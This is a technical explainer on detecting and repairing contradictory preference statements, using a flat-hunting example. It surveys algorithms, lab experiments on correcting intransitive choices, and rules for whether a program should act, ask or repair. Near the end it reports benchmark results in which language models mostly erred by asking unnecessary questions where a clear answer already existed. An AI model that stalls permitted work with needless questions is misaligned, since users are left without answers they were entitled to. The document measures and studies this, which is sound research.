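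The conditions don't apply directly to Dana, because all three statements come from one person. If they came from three different people, there would be three middle grounds: dropping s2, dropping s3 and weakening s1. Dropping s1 would violate the fifth condition, because the program could still keep A ≽ B. This is a good reason to try weakening a strict statement before dropping it, but it doesn't determine which statement to change.

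### When one statement produces many arrows

A general statement about features can produce many arrows, and several statements can produce the same arrow. Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, show that removing arrows is therefore different from removing statements. Their method is meant for groups, such as travellers who want a new airport near the city and residents who want it far away, but it also works for one person.

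Their example has five statements about two features. The table restates it using flats, where G and B again mean with and without a garden, and C and O mean centre and outskirts.

| | Statement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | A garden is better than none, whatever the location | GC ≻ BC, GC ≻ BO, GO ≻ BC, GO ≻ BO |
| p2 | In the centre, a garden is better than none | GC ≻ BC |
| p3 | Without a garden, the centre is better than the outskirts | BC ≻ BO |
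| p4 | Other things equal, the outskirts are better than the centre | GO ≻ GC, BO ≻ BC |
| p5 | Other things equal, no garden is better than a garden | BC ≻ GC, BO ≻ GO |

The graph has nine different arrows and eight cycles. A program that ignores the statements could remove every cycle by deleting the three arrows BO ≻ GO, BO ≻ BC and GC ≻ BC. This leaves the ranking GO ≻ BC ≻ GC ≻ BO. No selection of the five statements produces this ranking, because GO ≻ GC comes only from p4, which also produces the deleted arrow BO ≻ BC.

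Rauer and colleagues therefore remove whole statements, aiming to lose either as few statements or as few arrows as possible. The first objective has two solutions, {p3, p5} and {p4, p5}. Only {p3, p5} is optimal under the second, because removing p3 and p5 loses three arrows, while removing p4 and p5 loses four.

The difference affects the recommendation. Without p3 and p5, a flat with a garden in the outskirts is the single best outcome. Without p4 and p5, there is no ranking between that flat and a flat with a garden in the centre.

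Both problems take the whole induced graph as input, rather than the list of statements. They are NP-complete because the feedback arc set problem is the special case in which every arrow comes from its own statement.

Rauer and colleagues solve these problems with integer linear programming, a standard method for minimising a sum under linear conditions on whole numbers. Each statement and each arrow has a variable that equals 1 if the program removes it and 0 if not. The program must remove at least one arrow from every cycle, and it can remove an arrow only if it removes all the statements that produce it. It minimises the number of removed statements or, with some extra conditions, the number of removed arrows.

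A graph can have exponentially many cycles, so the program doesn't list them all in advance. It finds a few, finds the best removal for those, and checks whether any cycles remain. If so, it adds them and solves the problem again. In the example, the first few cycles might all contain an arrow that only p5 produces, so the program would remove p5 alone. It would then find the cycle between p3 and p4 and add it in the second round. Considering more cycles can never make the best removal smaller, so the first removal that leaves no cycles is optimal.

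For their experiments, Rauer and colleagues generated random preferences over three to nine yes-or-no features and merged them in groups of three to simulate three people. One dataset contained CP-nets, and the other contained CP-theories, whose statements can override less important features. The table shows how much optimizing each objective worsens the other.

| Average ratio | CP-nets | CP-theories |
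|---|---|---|
| Arrows lost when removing the fewest statements, relative to the minimum | 1.06 | 1.3 |
| Statements removed when losing the fewest arrows, relative to the minimum | 1.61 | 1.56 |

Removing the fewest statements was therefore the better compromise. When several removals tied for smallest, choosing among them by the number of arrows lost made little difference, especially for CP-nets.

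On CP-net instances with nine features, which had about 470 statements and 4,000 arrows, the program took about 60 to 90 seconds. A program that removed arrows without regard to the statements took more than 10,000 seconds, probably because it had to deal separately with many similar cycles that removing one statement would break.

Even the smallest removals discarded more than a third of the statements and nearly half of the arrows in the nine-feature CP-nets. Repairing one person's statements should usually require removing less, since they are unlikely to conflict as much as three random sets of preferences. Rauer and colleagues only remove statements, and leave weakening them to future work.

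### Withdrawing a preference that other preferences imply

If a person withdraws a preference, deleting it isn't enough when other preferences still imply it. In *Efficient minimal preference change*, Alechina, Liu and Logan study minimal contraction, which removes the fewest preferences needed to stop the rest from implying the withdrawn one. They adapted the idea from belief revision theory, which studies how to give up a belief while changing the others as little as possible.

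In their example, Alice prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to bananas. She has also said that she prefers apples to oranges and pears to bananas. She then learns that bananas are much healthier than apples, and now prefers bananas to apples. Her old preferences imply the opposite in two ways, through oranges and through pears, so she has to break both chains. She can do this by removing two statements in either of two ways:

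- Remove "oranges over bananas" and "pears over bananas". With the new preference, her ranking is bananas, apples, pears, oranges.
- Remove "apples over oranges" and "apples over pears". Her ranking is then pears, oranges, bananas, apples.

Both removals are the same size, but apples come second in one ranking and last in the other. The algorithm of Alechina and colleagues always cuts the same end of each chain, which here gives the first ranking. That ranking suits Alice if she has learned something good about bananas, but the second would make more sense if she had learned something bad about apples, even though the same formula expresses the new preference in both cases.

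The algorithm takes time proportional to the number of options. It works on a list that already contains every consequence of transitivity, so each longer chain has a two-step shortcut, and breaking the shortcuts is enough. (This doesn't conflict with the advice to remove cycles first, because the old list is consistent.)

Withdrawing several preferences together is NP-hard, and withdrawing them one at a time can remove too much. Suppose somebody prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, and wants to withdraw both preferences for X. Removing those two is enough. But if the program withdraws "X over Z" first, it may also remove "Y over Z", because "X over Z" would otherwise still follow from the other two preferences. It then still has to remove "X over Y".

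### Is the smallest change the best one?

Making the smallest change works well when mistakes are rare and each answer can be checked against many others. In the example with 45 comparisons, one answer disagreed with eight separate chains, so it was clearly the one to drop. Dana compared each pair of flats only once, so the number of removals gives no reason to suspect one statement over another.

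The size of a change also depends on how the program counts. If Dana repeats s2 in different words, dropping that comparison takes two removals, so the program will drop s1 or s3 instead. The repetition might show conviction, but it might only mean that Dana answered the same question twice on a form. Suppose Dana had said "Birch is at least as good as Cedar and Elm". If the program stores this as one statement, dropping it also loses the comparison with Elm, which caused no problem. If the program stores it as two, it can keep the comparison with Elm. "I prefer a garden" is one statement but can produce a huge number of arrows, so removing it is a small change if the program counts statements and can be a very large one if it counts arrows.

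Logically equivalent lists of statements to withdraw can give different results. Alechina and colleagues give the example of a person who has found A, B and C equally good. If the person withdraws "A equals B" and "A equals C", the program can keep "B equals C". If the person also withdraws "B equals C", the program must remove that too, although it follows from the other two.

Ties between repairs are common too. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the blogger niplav proposes replacing a whole preference graph with the strict ranking that requires adding or deleting the fewest arrows. If all three arrows between Dana's flats are treated alike, three rankings are equally close, each with a different flat on top. Ties can also arise without any contradiction. If Dana has said only that Ash is better than Birch, placing Cedar above, between or below them requires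 adding the same number of arrows. Across all possible graphs with four options, niplav found an average of 3.39 nearest rankings, and the average seemed to rise with the number of options.

The method is also slow because it tries every ranking, and seven options have 5,040 possible rankings. It treats missing comparisons as faults, so it adds preferences the person never stated. niplav asks whether adding information is a larger change than removing it, and a commenter suggests weighting the two differently. Another commenter argues that people's preferences about their own preferences should eventually guide the repair.

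Other evidence can matter more than size. Suppose Dana made s1 in March, s2 in April and s3 in June. A program that trusts newer statements more would drop s1, which puts Birch at or tied for the top. With the earlier confidences, it would drop s2 and favour Cedar. Recency is the better guide if Dana's mind has changed, but it would be misleading if s3 was a slip. Counting removals is most useful for making a short list of repairs, and evidence about the cause of the conflict should decide between them. (Whether the program should apply the result without asking Dana is a separate decision.)

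### Recording a repair so that it can be undone

A program should mark a dropped statement as inactive instead of deleting it, and keep the original formula of any statement it weakens. For each repair, it should record:

- the wording, source and date of every statement in the conflict
- the kind of order it assumed, such as a total preorder
- the formulas before and after the change
- the rule and any weights that determined the choice
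- the other repairs that were equally good or nearly so
- whether the person approved the change
- any recommendation that relied on it.

Bienvenu and colleagues give every fact in their database an identifier and store information such as its date separately. The same arrangement would let a preference program change its rule for choosing repairs without editing the statements.

The program should also keep Dana's statements separate from the conclusions it draws from them. If it drops s2, the remaining statements imply that Cedar is better than Birch. When it restores s2, it has to discard that conclusion, which it can do only if it has recorded that the conclusion came from s1 and s3.

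Undoing a repair may also require a new consistency test, because Dana may have added or withdrawn statements since the repair. If Dana has withdrawn s1, the program can restore s2, since the conflict that justified dropping it no longer exists. If Dana has instead added that Cedar is clearly better than Birch, restoring s2 would create a conflict with that new statement.

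## Asking the person about a conflict

A repair is easier to defend if the person has agreed to it, so a program can show Dana the conflict and ask what to change. Rubinstein's remark that people feel embarrassed by their own intransitive answers suggests that most would want to correct them. Economists and psychologists have tested this, mostly with lotteries. Their results differ, partly because they asked people in different ways.

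### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) count a rule violation as a mistake if the person would not keep it after understanding what the rule and their choices imply. They looked for such mistakes in a three-stage experiment with 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students.

In the first stage, participants saw rules drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. Under the transitivity rule, someone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A in a choice between A and C. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it applied to their choices or to choose for themselves. One randomly drawn decision, possibly one determined by a rule, set their pay, so they had a reason to select only rules they trusted.

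Six of the rules were axioms, or standard principles of rational choice. Besides transitivity, they included independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which a person who picks A from A, B and C also picks A when only A and B are available. Another six were "control" rules with the opposite conclusions, and six more were meaningless distractors. Under the control for transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C gets C in a choice between A and C. Participants who selected rules only to please the researchers or to save effort would have selected the controls too.

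On average, about 85% of participants wanted to follow each axiom, and about 10% wanted to follow each control. For transitivity, the figures were 83% and 11%.

In the second stage, participants made 33 lottery choices that the researchers had picked to produce violations. People who had selected an axiom broke it about as often as people who hadn't. Of those who had selected transitivity, 43% violated it.

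In the third stage, participants saw each rule they had selected beside the choices that broke it, with a note that the rule implied a different choice. They could change the lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. The table counts violations, so a person who broke a rule twice appears twice.

| What participants did | All six axioms (468 violations) | Transitivity (41) | Control for transitivity (22) |
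|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 66% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 5% | 50% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 17% | 23% |
| Did both, or changed choices and still broke the rule | 3% | 12% | 27% |

People were much more willing to correct their choices for transitivity than for the axioms as a whole. Nobody changed their choices to fit the opposite of transitivity, which would be surprising if participants were just following the on-screen suggestions.

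Participants may have left some conflicts alone only because they were tired. They left 31% alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second version, participants had to pay $1 to make their own choice instead of using a rule. They selected more rules, faced more conflicts, and left 33% alone at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

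### A reanalysis and a contrary result

Nielsen and Rehbeck's main comparison pooled the six axioms and treated every violation as separate evidence, so people with many violations had more influence on the result. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the same data, corrected for this, and compared each axiom with its own control. Participants were significantly more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom in only two cases, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

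Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 451 people that tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. People who had selected that axiom and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, against 7% for the control. The effect was smaller than in the laboratory. Of the online participants, 51% selected the control rule, compared with 12% originally, so many of them probably misunderstood the rules or paid little attention.

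They did not retest transitivity because so few people select its control and then break it, so the comparison for transitivity still depends on the original 41 violations and 22 control violations. Those 41 may also have been unusually easy to correct. In two of the three sets of lotteries that tested transitivity, one lottery was clearly the best, so Bayle and colleagues think violations there were mostly due to inattention.

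*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses lotteries that give people a reason to form a cycle. In this example, one random draw decides what all three lotteries pay.

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates missing out may choose Y over X, to avoid getting €5 when they could have had €14. They may choose Z over Y, to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and X over Z, to avoid getting €9 instead of €24.

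The researchers also left out the control rules, which might have made the axioms look better by comparison, and called each axiom a "choice assistant". At the end, all participants reviewed their choices, including those that broke no axiom. A violation counted as a mistake if the person ended up wanting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if they ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Among the 237 people in the main experiment, about 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional, and 73% for transitivity.

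Much of the difference from Nielsen and Rehbeck's result seems to come from which people were included in the analysis. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had selected the axiom at the start. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share for transitivity fell to 43%. The display probably matters less. Another 112 people saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, which doesn't draw attention to missed prizes, and their intentional share was 83% without the restriction.

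The classification can also wrongly count inaction as intention. A person who never wanted a choice assistant and clicked through the review without changing anything counts as violating the axiom on purpose, though they may only have wanted to make their own choices. Herweg and colleagues reply that people changed their view of the axiom in 29% of the intentional cases, against 3% of the mistakes, so tiredness can't explain all of the intentional cases. But in the other 71% of those cases, people's view of the axiom did not change.

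Together, the experiments suggest that many people who accept transitivity will correct a cycle when they see one. They don't justify assuming that everyone accepts it, or that a person who keeps a cycle has failed to understand the question.

### Asking for a ranking

A program could also skip the rule and ask the person to rank the options. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, did this with 596 Cornell students who made hypothetical choices between retirement investments. When a student's choices formed a cycle, the researchers showed the options together on a screen and explained that they couldn't work out how to rank them. The student could number the options from best to worst or tick a box marked "I do not want to rank these options!"

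The main results come from 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They ranked the options in 73% of the cycles they saw. By the end of the second session, cycles had fallen from 38% of the possible cases to 5%.

This fall is less impressive than it looks, because any complete ranking removes a cycle. The on-screen instructions also had students put tied options in any order, which turned ties into strict preferences. Agreement between the two sessions is better evidence that they weren't answering at random. Students' initial choices agreed across sessions 68% of the time, and their final choices 72%. This small increase suggests that reconsidering brought them slightly closer to a stable view.

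Benjamin and colleagues also showed students pairs of questions that presented the same choice in different ways. Students made their answers agree in 46% of the pairs they had answered inconsistently. They changed their answers in only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed, so a request to reconsider, by itself, rarely makes people change an answer. The study had no such check for the ranking screen.

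Of the students who refused to rank a cycle, 46% said they didn't know which option they preferred, 15% said the options were equally good, and 14% found ranking too hard. A refusal therefore often means the person is undecided, and doesn't show that they have a cyclic preference.

When students changed a pair of inconsistent answers, 46% said they had made a mistake at first, but 38% said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. A revised statement may therefore express a new preference instead of correcting a mistake in the original.

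Some people may also see nothing wrong with a cycle. Before making any choices, the students read about a game-show winner who prefers the first prize to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. More than half said they could imagine feeling that way.

### Arguments and pressure

In older experiments, researchers tried to persuade people. According to Benjamin and colleagues, in 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives arguments for and against several principles of choice, then discussed them with the executives for about half an hour. Most of the executives' choices followed the principles either at the start or after the discussion, but the discussion may have steered the executives. Tversky's 1969 lottery study included a small test of the same kind, in which students who had made intransitive choices endorsed transitivity after someone pointed out the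 violation.

Paul Slovic and Tversky got a different result in 1974 for the independence axiom, which says that a person who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Few of their 29 participants changed their choices when shown an argument against them. The choices were hypothetical and the sample was small, but Bayle and colleagues report that Humphrey and Kruse confirmed the result in two much larger studies in 2024 and 2025.

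In another experiment by Slovic and Tversky, people read arguments for and against the independence axiom before choosing. They rated the argument against it as more convincing, yet in one of the two problems most of them chose as the axiom requires. People can also break a principle they agree with, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often did with rules they had selected.

These studies provide little evidence about transitivity, which is simpler than independence. But they support a criticism Benjamin and colleagues make of Nielsen and Rehbeck's design, that a short, tidy rule is attractive on its own and nothing on the screen reminded participants why they might want to break it. The control rules don't solve this problem, because seeing an absurd rule doesn't give participants a good reason to reject a sensible one.

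Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment with 500 people tested only the independence axiom. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of violations, and changed them to fit its opposite equally often. Some people apparently accept any correction they are shown, at least when the rule is hard to understand.

Participants with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their lottery choices in 36% of the violations of independence and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. People who followed the axiom made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 for those who dropped it. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that fast clicks may indicate a strong preference for the axiom, but they could equally come from people who didn't think about it for long. A program shouldn't treat quick agreement as proof that the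 person has reconsidered.

The method that puts the least pressure on people is to let them revisit their choices without mentioning a conflict. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Breig and Feldman in which people made 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them. An index of how well the choices fitted standard theory, where 1 is a perfect fit, rose from 0.676 to 0.761. People corrected some inconsistencies without being told about them, but many remained.

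Asking people to write down their reasons can make their choices depend less on wording. In one experiment, it removed the difference between choices made when outcomes were described as lives saved and when they were described as lives lost. In three others, it only reduced such differences. But writing down reasons can also make people worse at decisions that depend on feelings, and choosing a home depends partly on feelings. So a program can let Dana explain an answer, but shouldn't require it.

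### From lottery choices to spoken statements

None of these experiments used spoken statements, so their percentages don't predict how often Dana would change one. The biggest difference is that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had to pick one lottery even if they found two equally good, so some of their cycles may come from forced choices. Dana says "I'd rather" for some preferences and "no worse than" for others, so a program has more information about which are strict.

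A program is more likely to misunderstand a sentence than a click on a lottery. So when Dana sees a conflict, the mistake may be in the program's interpretation rather than in what Dana said, and the experiments gave people no way to say so.

Taking back one's own words may also feel different from clicking another button. Dana might be more reluctant to do it, or more eager to appear consistent. Finding out would take an experiment with real statements.

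### Designing the question

The program should show only the smallest conflict, which it already extracted during the consistency test, and quote the person's exact words. Quoting lets Dana notice if the program misread a statement, whereas a paraphrase such as "you said Ash is much better" could introduce a misreading. The program should raise multiple conflicts one at a time and stop early, since Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left more conflicts alone when they had many to review.

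The program should ask whether a preference is strict before asking anyone to reverse it. Moving from "better" to "equally good" is a smaller change than moving from "better" to "worse", and it may only correct how the program interpreted the sentence. In Dana's case, it should check s1, the only strict statement.

Dana also needs the options "about the same", "I can't compare them" and "leave it". Without them, the question would be another forced choice. "Leave it" should count as no answer, so it doesn't confirm the three statements or show that Dana has a cyclic preference.

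The wording of the question should not push the person toward any particular answer. Benjamin and colleagues regret using "but" on their own screen, which said "In one question you chose" one option, "but in another question" the other. They recommend "and", because "but" hints at an error. Words such as "contradiction" and "mistake" suggest one more openly. The program can also vary the order in which it quotes the statements, so that it doesn't always cast doubt on the last one.

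It is harder to decide whether to mention the conflict at all. Slovic and Tversky recognised that the more a researcher does to make people understand a principle, the more pressure people feel to follow it. A reasonable compromise is to tell Dana that the program is asking because the statements don't fit into one ranking, without explaining transitivity or suggesting that they ought to fit.

Developers can measure any remaining pressure by occasionally asking the same kind of question about consistent statements. If people change those almost as often as conflicting ones, the question itself is prompting most of the changes.

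### A bad question for Dana

> You said you'd rather have Ash than Birch, but you also said Birch is at least as good as Cedar and Cedar is no worse than Ash. That's a contradiction. Which flat do you want?

If the person can answer only by naming a flat, the program treats that flat as strictly best and keeps every earlier statement consistent with that choice.

| Dana's answer | Statement the program drops | Resulting order |
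|---|---|---|
| Ash | s3 | A ≻ B ≽ C |
| Birch | s1 | B ≻ C ≽ A |
| Cedar | s2 | C ≻ A ≻ B |

Every answer produces a consistent set, but each one makes the program drop a different statement, and Dana never learns which. Somebody who likes the flats equally still has to name one, and the program records it as better than the other two. Before Dana has had a chance to think about it, the words "but", "contradiction" and "really" also signal that something needs correcting.

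### A good question for Dana

> You said "I'd rather have Ash than Birch", "Birch is at least as good as Cedar" and "Cedar is no worse than Ash". I can't find one ranking that fits all three. You don't have to change anything. If you think only of Ash and Birch, is one better, are they about the same, or can't you compare them? We can also leave this unresolved.

| Dana's answer | What the program does | Resulting order |
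|---|---|---|
| "Ash is better" | Keeps s1 and asks about Cedar | Depends on the next answer |
| "Birch is better" | Replaces s1 with B ≻ A | B ≽ C ≽ A, with at least one strict step |
| "About the same" | Asks whether all three flats are equally good | A ~ B ~ C if Dana says yes, otherwise none yet |
| "I can't compare them" | Replaces s1 and reads s3 as "not A ≻ C" | B ≽ C, with Ash incomparable to both |
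| "Leave it" | Keeps all three statements and marks the conflict as open | None |

"About the same" needs the extra check because a tie between Ash and Birch would force Cedar to tie with them too, which Dana may not have meant. If Dana says that the flats aren't all equally good, "about the same" probably meant a small difference, and the program should store the answer without deriving a constraint from it. The program shouldn't just drop s1, because that would put Birch first or joint first, even though Dana began by saying that Ash was better than Birch.

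Dana may not realize that answering "I can't compare them" conflicts with the plain reading of s2 and s3, which together make Birch at least as good as Ash. The answer fits only if "Cedar is no worse than Ash" meant merely that Ash isn't better than Cedar. The program should confirm this reading with Dana before using the order.

If Dana says that Ash is better, s1 is strict and at least one of the statements about Cedar has to change before a total preorder can fit. The next question doesn't need to single out either of them:

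> Where would you put Cedar, compared with Ash and Birch? "About the same as both", "I can't compare it" and "leave it" are fine answers too.

| Dana's answer | Resulting order | What happens to s2 and s3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Better than Ash" | C ≻ A ≻ B | s2 changes |
| "As good as Ash" | C ~ A ≻ B | s2 changes |
| "Between them" | A ≻ C ≻ B | Both change |
| "As good as Birch" | A ≻ B ~ C | s3 changes |
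| "Worse than Birch" | A ≻ B ≻ C | s3 changes |
| "About the same as both" | A semiorder with A ≻ B, where Cedar ties with each | Both stay |
| "I can't compare it" | A ≻ B, with Cedar incomparable to both | s2 goes, and s3 means only "not A ≻ C" |
| "Leave it" | None | Both stay, and the conflict remains open |

The first five answers cover all the total preorders in which Ash is better than Birch. One of these answers, "between them", changes two statements, so a program that offered only the smallest repairs would not have suggested it.

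Dana might instead repeat that Birch is at least as good as Cedar and that Cedar is no worse than Ash. The program should then record that Dana saw the cycle and kept it. Repeating the statements is stronger evidence of a cyclic preference than answering "leave it".

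## Choosing whether to act, ask or repair

Before asking Dana about a conflict, the program should check whether the answer could change which flat it should recommend. If not, the question would take up Dana's time without improving the recommendation.

### Acting on what every possibility shares

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give a rule for requests that leave something out or that nothing can satisfy:

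- Act if at least one option is acceptable however the missing information turns out.
- Ask if every possibility allows some option, but no option is acceptable under all of them.
- Propose a change to the requirements if no option meets them.

For missing preferences, the rule depends on the set

R = ⋂ Γ(p, f, C), taken over every p in Comp(P)

P is what people have said about their preferences, and Comp(P) contains every complete ranking that agrees with it. The objective is f, the set of hard requirements is C, and Γ(p, f, C) contains the options that are acceptable if p is the true ranking. The program lists the acceptable options for each ranking in Comp(P) and keeps those that appear on every list. If any remain, it can choose one of them, even if the lists differ otherwise.

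Li and colleagues illustrate the rule with four residents who must share one of four apartments. In the first two rows of the table, the aim is to choose the apartment that ranks as high as possible for the least satisfied resident.

| What the program knows | Best apartment | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One resident hasn't compared apartments 1 and 3 | 1, whichever they prefer | Act |
| The same resident hasn't compared apartments 1 and 2 | 1 or 2, depending on the answer | Ask the resident |
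| The aim is either the lowest total of ranks or the most first choices | 4 under both | Act |
| The aim could also be to help the least satisfied resident | 4 or 1, depending on the aim | Ask which aim applies |
| Rent at most 10,000, commute at most 18 minutes | Only 3 qualifies | Act |
| Rent at most 7,000, commute at most 18 minutes | None qualifies | Propose a rent limit of 10,000 or a commute limit of 52 minutes |

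The rule covers one kind of problem at a time. If a request has both missing preferences and impossible requirements, it makes sense to start with the requirements, because no apartment can meet them, whatever the preferences turn out to be.

### From missing preferences to contradictory ones

Li and colleagues don't apply their rule to contradictory statements. No ranking satisfies all of Dana's statements, so Comp(P) is empty and there are no lists to compare. If the program treated this like an impossible rent limit and changed whichever statement was easiest to change, it would be choosing the flat for Dana, because each possible change favours a different flat.

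An extension of the rule, not in their paper, replaces the completions with the orders left by each minimal repair. A repair is minimal if restoring any statement it removes would bring back a conflict. The program acts if some option is at least as good as every other option in all of these orders, and asks otherwise.

The extension accepts only what follows from every repair. *Consistent Query Answers in the Presence of Universal Constraints* (2008) credits Arenas and colleagues with this earlier standard for databases.

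In Dana's case, no flat is best under all three repairs, so the program should ask.

Suppose Dana views a fourth flat, Larch, and says it is better than each of the others. These statements aren't part of any cycle, so every minimal repair keeps them and ranks Larch first. The program can therefore recommend Larch without settling the conflict, but it should keep a record of it, because the conflict will matter again if somebody else rents Larch.

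The most useful question may be one that settles the recommendation without resolving the conflict. If all Dana has said about Larch is that it is better than Ash and Birch, Larch still comes first when the program drops s1 or s3, but Cedar could be better than Larch when it drops s2. The program can ask Dana to compare Larch with Cedar. If Larch is at least as good, the program can recommend it and leave the original three statements unchanged.

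The extended rule is very cautious, because a single implausible repair can prevent the program from acting. In the earlier example with 45 comparisons and one mistake, one minimal repair keeps the mistaken answer, drops eight correct ones and puts the worst flat first. The rule therefore makes the program ask, although that repair is very unlikely to be right. A rule that weights repairs by plausibility would avoid this.

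### Looking for an option that nothing beats

A program can sometimes find a reasonable choice without listing the repairs. In *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences*, Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues (2009) point out that a cycle doesn't prevent a rational choice if some outcome is undominated, meaning no other outcome is better. They call a set of statements satisfiable if it leaves at least one such outcome.

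Suppose Dana says "In the centre, I'd rather have a garden" and "In the centre, if there's a lift, I'd rather not have a garden." Under a ceteris paribus reading, these statements contradict each other for central flats with a lift. But the program can still suggest a central flat with a garden and no lift, because neither statement ranks anything above it. In the earlier four-step cycle through gardens and locations, the program has nothing to suggest, because each of the four outcomes has another above it.

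Removing statements can't create a new reason to reject an option, so an undominated option stays undominated under every repair by removal. However, being undominated is weaker than being best. In the example with lifts, every flat in the outskirts is undominated too, but only because Dana hasn't said anything about the outskirts.

Domshlak and colleagues prove that testing satisfiability is NP-complete. The test is still easier in principle than deciding whether any order fits, because a program can quickly check whether a given outcome is undominated. They also give a polynomial-time method that works when the dependencies between features form no cycle and each feature depends on only a few others. With 200 flats on the market, the program can check each one.

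### How well language models decide when to ask

Li and colleagues tested four language models on 4,320 tasks about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching two groups of people. Exact solvers determined the correct responses. The tasks came in matched pairs. Both tasks in a pair had the same kind of problem, such as a missing preference, but the model should act in one and intervene in the other by asking a question or proposing a change. A model that asked about every missing preference would make the right decision in half of those tasks but never in both tasks of a pair.

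| Model | Correct decisions | Both decisions in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 87.3% | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% |

The scores for pairs are lower mainly because a model has two chances to make a mistake. If GPT-6-Astra's errors on the two halves of a pair were independent, it would get 85.3% of the pairs right, almost exactly its actual score.

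The models erred mostly by asking or repairing when they should have acted. Half of the tasks called for action, but these accounted for 303 of GPT-6-Astra's 321 errors and 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551. In one scheduling task, for example, slot 2 was best under one possible ranking and tied for best with slot 4 under the other. Claude-5-Sonnet asked for the missing comparison, although slot 2 was acceptable either way.

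Claude-5-Sonnet made the same mistake in a simpler test, where the prompt listed the acceptable options under each possibility. It got 451 of 480 tasks right. All 29 errors were unnecessary questions in tasks where several options appeared on every list. Hosseini and colleagues found that older models often made the opposite mistake, giving a definite answer when none followed from the stated preferences. The tasks and models differ too much to show a trend, but a developer should test for both mistakes.

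The instructions also affected the results. Li and colleagues gave three of the models the same 2,160 tasks under three versions of the instructions: the original wording, one with an explicit description of the required response, and one with an added request for evidence, such as the best option under each possible ranking. In the table, the first figure is the share of correct decisions, and the second is the share of responses that also contained a valid action, question or change to the requirements.

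| Model | Original wording | Explicit description | Description and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 93% / 51% | 95% / 94% | 98% / 97% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 92% / 51% | 96% / 96% | 97% / 97% |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 86% / 32% | 91% / 87% | 94% / 92% |

The second figure rose so much partly because the original wording didn't always specify the format that the automatic checker required. The rise in correct decisions is smaller but more interesting, because it shows that describing the response in more detail can change whether a model asks. For a conflict like Dana's, a developer could require a list of the best flats under each repair, preferably from a solver, before the model decides.

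The benchmark tests missing information and impossible requirements, not contradictory statements. Each preference task leaves out just one comparison, so there are only two rankings to consider. The scores therefore don't measure how well these models would handle a conflict with many possible repairs.

### When another question is worth its cost

The act-or-ask rule ignores how much a wrong choice would matter. Two other rules take this into account. One limits the worst possible loss, and the other compares the expected benefit of a question with the burden of asking it.

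Suppose the program assumes that exactly one of Dana's statements is false. It gives each possibility a probability and estimates how well each flat would suit Dana, out of 100. (These numbers are invented, but they agree with the order left by each repair.)

| False statement | Probability | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 10% | 70 | 100 | 80 |
| s2 | 50% | 90 | 50 | 100 |
| s3 | 40% | 100 | 70 | 60 |

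*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) defines an option's maximum regret as the most that another option could beat it by. Ash could fall 30 points short of the best flat, Cedar 40 and Birch 50. The minimax regret choice is the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is Ash. The program keeps asking questions until that smallest regret falls below a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is 10 points, the program needs to ask Dana a question, because Ash's maximum regret is 30.

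*RIGA* (2023) notes that an option chosen this way is certain to be optimal if its maximum regret is zero. The act-or-ask rule allows the program to act in this case, so a positive tolerance extends the rule to options that are nearly best under every repair.

The value of information is the expected improvement in the decision from hearing the answer to a question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate it as

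VoI(q) = expected score after the answer to q − expected score of acting now

For each question q, the program subtracts the utility lost by asking from VoI(q). It asks the question with the largest difference if that difference is positive, and otherwise it acts.

Ash's expected score is 0.1 × 70 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.4 × 100 = 92, compared with 82 for Cedar and 63 for Birch. So the program should choose Ash if it acts now, even though the most probable repair puts Cedar first. If a question revealed exactly which statement was false, the program could always choose the best flat and score 100. This is a gain of 8 points, so the program should ask the question if the inconvenience to Dana amounts to less than 8 points.

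A single comparison is worth less:

- Comparing Ash with Birch raises the expected score to 95, so it is worth 3 points.
- Comparing Ash with Cedar raises it to 98, so it is worth 6.

On these numbers, the program should ask about Ash and Cedar first if it is confident that it translated s1 correctly. Otherwise, it may still be better to ask first whether s1 was meant strictly.

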